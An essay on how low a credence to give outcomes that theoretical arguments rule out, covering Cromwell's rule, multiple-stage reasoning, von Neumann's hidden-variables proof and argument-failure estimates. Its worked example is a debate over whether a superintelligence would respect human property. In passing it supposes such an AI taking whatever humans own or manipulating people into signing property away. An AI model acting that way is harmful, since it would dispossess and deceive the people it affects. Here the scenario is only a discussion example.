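# How low a probability to give an outcome that theory rules out, with the case of superintelligence and property rights

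## A probability for something theory rules out

People give an outcome a low probability either because it has rarely happened or because they have an argument that it cannot happen. Lightning kills few people in a year, so any one person's chance of dying that way is small. Patent examiners reject perpetual motion machines because physics rules them out, without checking how often such machines work. How low a probability should be when it rests on an argument is a problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. The problem matters wherever people have to judge events that have never occurred.

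In early 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, were arguing over whether people who hold shares in AI companies might one day own galaxies. This assumes that property rights outlast the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Such an AI could presumably take whatever humans own. One commenter could imagine it leaving some property in human hands, for instance because the people who controlled it divided the universe among a company's shareholders, and gave that scenario roughly 1 or 2%. The commenter gave a much lower probability to a scenario in which a superintelligence respects property because it has derived from objective moral principles that doing so is right. Several strong theoretical arguments ruled this out in advance, the commenter wrote, so the probability was "not 1%, but like 1e-6"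 (one in a million), or else too low to be worth calibrating.

The commenter may well be right that this will not happen, but putting the chance at one in a million is a far stronger claim. Someone can believe quite firmly that it will not happen and still give it a 1% chance. What would have to be true for one in a million to be the right number?

### What one in a million claims

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. It describes the state of that person's information, so two people who know different things can hold different credences in the same claim without either having made a mistake. Bets make the idea concrete. Suppose a ticket pays $1 million if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone whose credence is one in a million should value the ticket at about $1 and gladly sell it for $5. Someone at 1% should want $10,000. (Bets about superintelligence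 usually have the drawback that the winner may be in no position to collect. This one is a rare exception, since the ticket pays only in a world where property survives.)

The commenter's other estimates in the thread assumed that somebody does build a superintelligence, and the natural reading of the one in a million is that it assumes this too. That makes it a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given another. For an outcome X and a condition S,

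$$P(X \mid S) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } S)}{P(S)}$$

If a person thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence ever arrives, a probability of one in a million given superintelligence becomes one in two million overall. That difference is small, but it can be large when the chance of superintelligence is lower. People who argue about tiny probabilities are often assuming different conditions.

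Odds are another way to write a probability. They compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999. The advantage of odds is that evidence multiplies them. If an observation is twice as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds on the claim halve, and that factor of two is one bit of evidence. Ten bits make a factor of 1,024. Twenty make 1,048,576. So a person who starts from even odds needs about 20 bits of evidence against a claim to end up at one in a million, and under 7 to end up at 1%:

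$$\log_2 999{,}999 \approx 19.9 \qquad\qquad \log_2 99 \approx 6.6$$

If a stranger either knows in advance how a fair coin will land or is merely guessing, each correct call is one bit of evidence that they know. Twenty correct calls in a row are 20 bits. The first seven would take an observer past the 1% mark, and the other thirteen cover roughly the factor of 10,000 between 1% and one in a million, which the commenter crossed in half a sentence.

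In the commenter's favour, though, nobody has to start from even odds. The story is quite specific, since it requires a superintelligence that respects property for one particular reason out of many. A person might give a story that detailed only one chance in a thousand before hearing any argument against it. The arguments would then have to supply about 10 bits rather than 20, which is still a lot for an argument in philosophy.

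Calibration also shows how strong the claim is. A person is well calibrated when their credences match results, so that about 10% of the claims they give 10% turn out true. Giving an outcome a probability of one in a million therefore means expecting that, of a million outcomes ruled out by equally good arguments, about one would happen anyway. That probability has to include the chance that the argument is unsound for any reason, such as a false premise, a slip in the reasoning or a word that changed its meaning halfway through.

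Nobody has a personal record long enough to support a probability of one in a million. At ten such judgements a day, a million of them would take about 274 years. Shorter records are weak evidence. Someone whose true error rate is one in 2,000, or 500 times the claimed rate, still has about a 60% chance of making a thousand of these judgements without a mistake, and could end up feeling infallible. Any justification for one in a million therefore has to come from the quality of the arguments.

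The commenter's caveat about not bothering to calibrate suggests that "one in a million" could simply mean "no". Plenty of people talk this way. In 2015 some sceptics gave the same figure, or a lower one, for the chance of human-level AI within the century. This is harmless in conversation, but it matters if somebody uses the number in a calculation, because whatever it multiplies will come out 10,000 times smaller than it would at 1%.

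### Counting and arguing

Someone whose train was late on 30 of the last 100 mornings can use that frequency as empirical grounds for giving a 30% chance that it will be late tomorrow. Theoretical grounds are premises that imply an outcome cannot or will not happen. Suppose a man hears that his sister Maria was at a party in Leeds at eight on Saturday evening. He says this is impossible, because at eight she was on a plane to Lisbon. He has two premises, that she was on the plane and that nobody can be in two places at once, and if both are true, his conclusion is certain. The first premise could be false, since her flight may have been cancelled, but the second is about as secure as any belief and makes the argument seem more certain than the first premise justifies.

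Counting reaches low probabilities slowly. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century what to expect of an event that has never happened in *n* trials, if the trials are all alike and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start. The probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 100 punctual mornings, the chance of a late train is 1 in 102, or about 1%. Reaching one in a million takes 999,998 punctual mornings, which is more than 2,700 years of commuting. Laplace's assumptions are crude, and a sensible commuter would know other things about trains, but the formula gives a fair idea of how many observations a person needs to reach a probability this low, when someone relying on an argument can reach it in one step.

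Laplace's formula can't help with superintelligence because there are no past cases to count. With *n* = 0 it gives a probability of one half, which reflects only the lack of data, and nobody should believe that figure about the moral motives of a future machine. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on a 2024 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, since both are would-be sciences of something nobody has yet found. According to the essay, much of the writing on superintelligence is informed speculation that draws on philosophy, computer science and analogies with evolution, and a surprising amount of the intuition behind it comes from science fiction.

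Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence for or against the claim that one would respect property out of moral conviction. Today's AI systems may offer hints, but applying those hints to a superintelligence also requires a theoretical argument. Nearly all of the commenter's 20 bits must therefore come from theory.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* also raises a more basic worry than missing data, which is that the concepts people use to reason about very different minds may be too human. This seems to me a problem for confident arguments on either side. An argument about what would or would not move a superintelligence has to use words like "goal", "reason" and "principle", which people developed for talking about one another. If those words fit the machine badly, an argument can be valid at every step and still reach a conclusion that doesn't describe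 anything real.

Theoretical grounds can still be strong, and some justify far more than 20 bits. We don't need a survey of mathematicians to know that two even numbers never add up to an odd one, and a credence of one in a million that somebody will find such a pair tomorrow would be far too high. Arguments about the motives of minds that haven't been built are much less rigorous than arithmetic, and whether the commenter's figure is justified depends on how much less rigorous they are.

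### Why not zero

Although one in a million may seem too high for an outcome that theory rules out, the statistician Dennis Lindley gave the standard reason for not lowering it to 0. Under what he named Cromwell's rule, only statements that are false as a matter of logic get a probability of 0, and only statements that are true as a matter of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4, get a probability of 1. The name comes from a letter of 3 August 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

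One line of mathematics explains the rule. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a claim H in the light of evidence E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If P(H) is 0, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is also 0, so no evidence E can raise the probability of H. Lindley therefore advised giving a little probability, perhaps as little as one in a million, to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

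A credence of one in a million, by contrast, can rise fairly quickly with evidence. Suppose each piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Six independent pieces bring the credence up to about even odds, and two more bring it to about 99%. The small difference between 0 and one in a million therefore determines whether a person can learn that the claim is true. Moving from one in a million to 1% takes about 13 bits of evidence, but no finite amount can move a credence from 0 to one in a million.

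A real person who had said 0 and then saw the cheese would change their mind, and the mathematics allows this. As the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967, Bayes' theorem only connects credences that a person holds at the same time. It takes a further rule to say that on learning E, the person should adopt P(H | E) as the new credence in H. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had published a more flexible version of that rule in 1965, which also covers uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. A credence of 0 stays at 0 under both versions. To raise it, the person has to break the rule and admit that the original 0 was a mistake, which is roughly what Cromwell was asking of the Scots.

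Philosophers disagree about whether the ban on 0 should cover every possible claim, a requirement they call regularity. Its defenders also argue that a person who gives 0 to something possible should be willing to accept a bet that might lose and can never win. The philosopher Alan Hájek has raised several objections. In one, a dart with an infinitely fine tip lands at random somewhere on a line. At most ten points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, and a line has too many points for all of them to have positive probabilities within these limits. Almost every point must get 0, yet the dart will hit one of them. David Lewis and others answered that such points could have infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Hájek replies that for any such enlarged set of numbers, one can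 describe a set of possibilities too large for all of them to get positive probabilities. Timothy Williamson argues that infinitesimals also fail in the case of a fair coin tossed forever. If *p* is the probability that it always lands heads, then the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads is also *p*, because those tosses form a sequence of the same kind. But the whole sequence also needs the first toss to land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, so *p* = *p*/2, and only 0 satisfies that, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

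These objections look strong against regularity as a universal law, but they don't justify giving probability 0 to a superintelligence with moral scruples about property. They all depend on infinitely many finely divided possibilities, and the commenter's outcome is a single, broad one. Lindley's exception for logic could justify a 0 only if the arguments against the outcome amounted to a proof and the person were certain of having followed it correctly, which is hard to be because people do misread proofs.

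## Saying what is ruled out, and by what kind of argument

People can't judge how unlikely an outcome is until they agree on what would count as it happening. "A superintelligence respects property rights" doesn't specify whose property, how much of it, or for how long. One participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether King Charles owns England, and mentioned being the legal owner of a house while a bank held most of its value. So two people could live through the same future and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

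A better wording might be "Twenty years after the first superintelligence appears, AIs are able to take nearly everything humans own, yet at least half of what people owned on the day it appeared, by value, still belongs to them or to other humans who got it from them." The twenty years and the half are arbitrary, but someone with access to the records could apply them. The wording specifies "other humans" because the post that started the thread suggested that a superintelligence could get people to sign everything away in legally binding contracts, and a looser wording might force a judge to count this as respect for property.

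The wording also leaves out why the AIs behave this way, because motives are much harder to check than land registers. The reasons belong in a separate list of routes, meaning distinct ways the outcome could come about. AIs might leave property alone because they think taking it would be wrong. Many AIs might uphold property rules among themselves to avoid damaging fights, and those rules might cover humans too. Or human institutions might preserve property rights, for instance if a company's board controls the AI and has it divide the universe among the shareholders.

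The commenter's one in a million was for the moral route only, and the institutional route got 1 or 2%. If X is the outcome and each route excludes the others, the probabilities add up:

$$P(X) = P(\text{morality}) + P(\text{self-interest}) + P(\text{institutions}) + P(\text{other})$$

The list includes "other" because nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. The outcome is at least as likely as its most likely route. If the institutional route has a 1% probability, the total is at least 1%, whatever the probability of the moral route. Lowering the moral route's probability from one in a million to zero reduces the total by only 0.0001 of a percentage point.

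Arguing that a superintelligence won't respect property out of moral conviction doesn't show that it won't respect property at all. An argument about which moral principles a superintelligence would accept has no bearing on one that does whatever a board of directors tells it. The commenter didn't confuse the two claims, but a reader who remembered only that strong theoretical arguments had ruled something out might well think they had ruled out any respect for property, and would then be wrong by a factor of 10,000 on the commenter's own numbers.

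### Splitting a route into steps

A route usually needs several things to happen. For the institutional route, somebody has to learn how to make a superintelligence follow instructions, the people in charge have to survive any attempted coup, they have to care about what shareholders are owed, and so on. The probability of all the steps together is

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } S_2 \text{ and } S_3) = P(S_1)\;P(S_2 \mid S_1)\;P(S_3 \mid S_1 \text{ and } S_2)$$

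In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that people who multiply the probabilities of each step like this tend to get answers that are far too low. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which makes 1 in 64, or about 2%.

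By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prices in prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks the market figure down into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later wrote that his site had "basically got the Republican race wrong".

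One cause of the error is that each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived four rounds that the forecaster rated as coin tosses is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, and it is hard to imagine that surprise in advance. According to NECSI's *a lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Silver's calculation went wrong by treating the stages as independent, like six tosses in a row. Yudkowsky also thinks that people drift towards middling probabilities when asked about one step at a time, so a long enough list can make anything look impossible.

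The effect is large enough to account for the commenter's figure. Twenty steps at 50% each come to 1 in 1,048,576. If the right figure for each step, given the earlier ones, is 80%, they come to 1.2%. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance of a step in a story about superintelligence is 50% or 80%.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. That seems too strong, because the formula is correct and only the numbers people put into it are bad. Readers of the post also objected, and one quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. A sensible precaution is to estimate the probability of the whole route directly as well, since a direct estimate of 1% and a product of one in a million can't both be right.

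The opposite mistake is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) write in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this breaks what may be the simplest rule in probability: A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment they ran in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the likelihood of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

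Suppose that the chance of an invasion was 2%, and that an invasion would have ended relations half the time. The full story had a probability of 1%, so the plain suspension had to get at least 1%, plus something for every other quarrel that might have caused it. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the suspension, but it was also one more thing that had to happen. The essay *Burdensome Details* suggests that futurists can make whole sets of unsupported claims believable in this way. A story in which a board meets, consults the share register and allocates galaxies to shareholders has the same appeal. Anyone who gives that story 3% after giving 1% to the survival of property by any route has made the analysts' mistake.

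*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up routes can also inflate a probability. Giving each of ten separate routes a 3% chance seems modest, but the total is 30%. If the right figure for each was 0.3%, the total should have been 3%.

### Kinds of argument

Once we know which outcome and which route somebody wants to rule out, we can examine the argument. Let A be the statement that the argument against X is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Kinds of argument differ in how much they exclude when A is true, and in where they tend to go wrong.

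A proof from axioms rules out the most, because its conclusion has no exceptions if the axioms hold and every step is valid. Within mathematics, when a proof fails, the cause is usually a mistake in the deduction. When someone applies a proof to the world, the likelier error is that the axioms don't hold there. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but the angles of a triangle of light rays around the Sun don't add up to exactly that, because gravity curves space.

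No-go theorems in physics are proofs that no theory of a certain kind can reproduce certain facts. They are powerful because they cover theories nobody has thought of yet. When one fails, it is usually because of a premise that looked too natural to question.

Many impossibility claims in social science rest on equilibrium arguments. In these arguments, an outcome can't last because, given what people want and can do, somebody would gain by changing it. Such arguments are only as good as their account of what people want. One vote almost never decides a national election, and voting takes time, so people who cared only about the result would stay at home. More than 150 million Americans voted in 2020. The deduction was valid, but voters also care about things like doing their duty. An argument that AIs would have no interest in extending their own property rules to humans is also an equilibrium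 argument, and it requires a guess about what AIs will want.

Some arguments show only that X need not happen. The best-known one about the moral route is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, being superintelligent doesn't guarantee that an AI will respect property, or that it won't. Arguments like this are often sound, but they are a poor reason to bet against X, and people misuse them when they read "need not" as "will not".

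Analogies don't strictly exclude anything. The post that started the thread compares a superintelligence to the Spanish, who took the Aztecs' gold because they had the power to. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. There are also analogies that point the other way. Iceland, which has no army, won a dispute over fishing grounds with Britain in the 1970s, even though Britain had a navy.

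The commenter mentioned "several strong theoretical arguments" without listing them, but how low a probability they can justify depends on what kind they are. Even a conclusive proof that a superintelligence could have any goal would not justify a probability of one in a million, because it leaves open how many superintelligences would have the goal in question.

### Von Neumann's proof

The most famous failure of a no-go theorem comes from quantum mechanics. The theory describes an electron by its wave function, which usually gives only the probabilities of measurement results. Hidden variables would be further facts about the electron, missing from the theory, that settle each result in advance. Physicists had already explained the statistical behaviour of gases in a similar way, through molecules that nobody could track. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann gave what *On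 the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability* (2026) calls the first mathematical statement against hidden variables in quantum mechanics.

The physicists N. David Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions in the proof:

- Every measurable quantity has an average over a large collection of systems, and a quantity that can't be negative has an average that isn't negative.
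- Averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together.
- Each quantity corresponds to exactly one Hermitian operator, a mathematical object that can be written as a kind of matrix, and the square of the quantity (or any other function of it) corresponds to the square of the operator.
- The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

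From these von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages,

$$\operatorname{Exp}(R) = \operatorname{Tr}(UR)$$

where U is an operator that describes the collection, and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. He then showed that no collection obeying this formula has a definite value for every quantity. Electrons that shared the same hidden variables would form just such a collection, so it seemed that there could be no hidden variables.

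*Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub 2010) gives a short version for the spin of an electron, taken from the physicist John Bell. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any axis gives either +1 or −1. No experiment can measure it along two perpendicular axes, x and y, at once. The sum of the operators for x and y corresponds to a third measurement, which always gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fixed all three results, then among electrons with the same hidden variables, the average for each measurement would be its fixed result. For the averages to add, two numbers that are each +1 or −1 would have to sum to +√2 or −√2, but they can only sum to −2, 0 or 2.

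The German philosopher Grete Hermann published an objection in 1935. She accepted that averages add for any collection of electrons with the same wave function, since the theory's formula guarantees it. But the formula doesn't show that they add for smaller groups sorted by some feature that the theory leaves out. She wrote that the proof "runs in a circle", because von Neumann could apply the rule to those groups only by assuming that no such feature affects the results, which was what he had set out to prove.

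The spin example shows that hidden variables have little need for the rule. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons whose spin along x is always +1. Their spin along y will be +1 or −1 equally often, so the two averages are 1 and 0. The third measurement gives +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, so its average is 1, the sum of the other two. The averages add up across the whole collection, even though the three values could not add up for any single electron.

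Hermann's objection had little effect. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks 2018), which draws on her letters, reports that she sent an earlier version to several leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, agreed that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables but thought there were good physical reasons against them. By June 1934 Werner Heisenberg had persuaded her of this, so she accepted the proof's conclusion on physical grounds even though she had found the flaw in the proof. A mistake in an argument against X is a reason to stop relying on that argument, but X may still be false.

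The question of hidden variables seemed closed to most physicists. Von Neumann's book discouraged discussion of them for decades, according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021). *Grete Hermann* (2008) finds that Hermann's refutation of his proof went almost completely ignored for nearly 30 years.

In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Each particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle sits still in an empty box, yet measuring its momentum gives one of two equal and opposite values. The measurement changes the guiding wave and sets the particle moving, so the result isn't a value that the particle already had. Numbers produced like this have no reason to obey von Neumann's rule about sums. (Louis de Broglie had presented an early form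 of the theory in 1927, five years before the book came out.)

Bell later recalled that in 1952 "I saw the impossible done". In 1966, unaware of Hermann's work, he made the same diagnosis as she had, that von Neumann had required each hidden state to obey a rule that only has to hold for averages over those states. Bell then proved a better theorem, which requires averages to add only for quantities that an experiment can measure together. But he found that this theorem also relied on a doubtful premise, that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. In a 1988 interview, he called von Neumann's proof "foolish".

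Bub and Dieks defend von Neumann. They argue that when no experiment can measure R and S together, "R + S" has no obvious meaning, and that von Neumann used the rule about averages to define it. On this reading, the rule can't be false because it is a definition. The real assumption is that the sum defined this way corresponds to the sum of the operators, and the theorem shows that this correspondence must fail in any theory with hidden variables. It does fail in Bohm's theory, where what physicists measure as momentum isn't the particle's own momentum. Dieks adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every possible hidden variable, and that leading physicists in the 1950s understood this.

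Mermin and Schack answer that the assumption about operators already defines the sum. The rule about averages is then a substantive claim, which a theory can drop for its hidden states without changing ordinary quantum mechanics. This seems right, so it is hard to defend von Neumann's statement that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" for any non-statistical description to be possible. Bub reads those words generously, as meaning only that the link between quantities and operators would fail. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) gives what may be the fairest verdict, that von Neumann proved a correct and interesting theorem but took it to show more than it did.

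Nobody in this dispute thinks the theorem excludes all hidden variables, and nobody has found a mistake in the deduction. They disagree about what one premise means, more than 80 years after von Neumann wrote it down. A physicist who relied on the proof in 1940 might have given a probability of one in a million to anyone building a hidden-variable theory that matched quantum mechanics, but someone built one twelve years later.

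### What a computer can check

Computers can now check deductions far more thoroughly than people can. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The hypothesis is a claim that something can't happen. The zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all of them lie on a certain line, apart from one well-understood set. Computers had already checked trillions of these points without finding an exception, but checking more points could never rule out an exception among the rest.

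The next day, the people checking the proof announced that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib, and several programs written in different languages accepted the proof. For two of those programs, there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All 175,187 modules passed, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

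Much of this effort went into making sure that the code proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, shows why with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The formal version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

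Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. That is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, which is about numbers. But Lean would also accept von Neumann's theorem if the rule about averages were listed among the assumptions, because Lean doesn't check whether electrons obey the rule.

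The same would happen with an argument about superintelligence. Someone could enter two axioms, that every superintelligence pursues a single fixed goal and that nothing with a single fixed goal respects property. It would take a line or two to derive that no superintelligence respects property. The computer would confirm the derivation, but both axioms would be as doubtful as before. Checking a derivation also takes much less human work than it used to, but finding out whether a premise is true of the world hasn't become easier in the same way. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human labour, while in 2026 an AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

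### Doubting what logic settles

On 19 November 2026, the day before Alpöge released the proof, the Riemann hypothesis already followed from the axioms of mathematics. Under standard probability theory, anyone certain of those axioms should have given it a probability of 1. Yet a mathematician who gave it 95% that day was reasonable. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that logic alone settles, either because nobody has worked it out or because the person hasn't seen the reasoning.

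According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), standard probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be as sure of every logical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2. Mathematicians, however, gain confidence gradually. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. His result seemed to justify more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but the standard theory has no room for such a change in confidence and provides no way to calculate its size.

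The statistician I. J. Good dealt with this by letting probabilities change through thought alone. A chess player's estimate of the chance of winning can shift after ten minutes of looking at the board, although no piece has moved. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person may treat a claim as possible until they know it to be false, even if it was logically impossible all along. This requires much less than the standard theory does, and people can actually do it.

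*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves those probabilities over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are good enough if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and can lose only a limited amount could make unlimited profits. For example, a fast method might notice that about a tenth of the digits of pi are sevens, so the price of "the digit at this enormous position is a seven" should settle near 10 cents long before anyone can compute the digit. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and a mathematician can't use them to decide how far to trust a particular proof today.

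Logical uncertainty makes Lindley's exception for logic hard to use, and A needs a probability even when the premises are beyond question. A careful reader of von Neumann's book in 1932 could be unsure whether the theorem followed from its assumptions, even though the answer was already fixed by logic. The same reader could also be unsure whether hidden states had to obey the rule about averages, a question that can't be answered by logic alone.

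## The chance that the argument is wrong

Von Neumann's 1932 proof gave hidden variables a probability of zero, but only if the proof was sound, so a physicist who read it could not simply adopt that figure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about estimates of catastrophic risks. When scientists conclude that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure assumes their argument is sound. They may have made a mistake, and no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself wrong.

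### From an argument to a probability

An outcome X can happen although the argument against it is sound, or it can happen when the argument is unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The definition of conditional probability turns each term into a product, which gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

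$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The argument supplies only P(X | A), so the other two numbers need separate estimates. P(not A) is the probability of argument failure, meaning that a theory, model or calculation is wrong. P(X | not A) is the probability of the outcome if the argument fails.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that at one in a thousand too. Then

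$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so more work on the first would be wasted. If the scientists improved their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader's probability would fall by about a tenth of 1%. (A physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), and the same applies to that number.)

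If an argument gives an outcome a one-in-a-billion chance, doubt about the argument will almost always raise that probability, because there is almost no room below it. Doubt about an argument that something is nearly certain to happen makes it less certain. When an argument gives a middling figure, doubt could just as easily lower the probability as raise it. A small doubt about an argument that gives a 10% chance hardly changes the figure.

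Some arguments conclude that X is impossible. Then P(X | A) is 0, the first term disappears, and

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

This lets us work out what the LessWrong commenter's figure of one in a million requires. The numbers in each row below multiply to that figure.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Remaining probability required |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
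| 5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who gives the arguments a 5% chance of being wrong can reach one in a million only if they also believe that, were the arguments wrong, there would be just a 1 in 50,000 chance of a superintelligence respecting property for moral reasons. This calculation assumes that the arguments exclude the outcome completely if they are sound. An argument like the orthogonality thesis doesn't exclude the outcome even if it is sound, so the first term, which covers that case, is above zero and makes the total larger.

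### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out simple mistakes and the possibility that the science behind the model is wrong. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, such as Newton's. The astronomer then builds a model, deciding whether to include the other planets and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters, and calculates what the model implies.

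A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly right. Newton's theory is false, strictly speaking, but it predicts the paths of most asteroids well enough. It is useless for electrons in atoms. So the question is whether a theory is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the job. If T stands for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\;P(M \mid T)\;P(C)$$

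Suppose an astronomer is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model if the theory is adequate, and 99% sure of the calculations. Multiplying these gives about 93%, which leaves about a 7% chance that the argument fails.

The second factor is a conditional probability because people derive models from theories, and a model based on a bad theory will probably be bad too. Multiplying separate probabilities for T and M would therefore be a mistake. Ord and colleagues treat the calculations as independent of the theory and the model, since a person can do correct arithmetic on a hopeless model. That is roughly right, though perhaps not entirely. They warn that scientists who expect a certain answer tend to build models that produce it, and such scientists may also stop checking their arithmetic once they get that answer.

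Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. Other errors stay hidden for years. A search routine in the standard library of the programming language Java was in use for nine years before somebody found that it failed on very large lists.

### How often people get things wrong

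There is no record of how often arguments that seemed sound turned out to be wrong, so Ord and colleagues use substitutes. The first is the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. A 2007 analysis of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. It estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted.

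Papers are also retracted for fraud, however. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest mistakes. In 2012, Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall reviewed 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed 21% of the retractions to error and 67% to misconduct. The retraction rate is therefore weaker evidence about honest mistakes than it looked in 2008.

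Dosing errors in hospitals indicate how often people get simple arithmetic wrong. Studies found errors in 1.2% to 31% of drug charts, with a median of about 5% of the times a patient was given a drug. Between 15 and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1 or 2% of the time, even though they knew a mistake could kill someone. Ord and colleagues suppose that scientists make fewer mistakes, because they are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but probably not fewer by many orders of magnitude. They suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. At that rate, an argument with 30 calculations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

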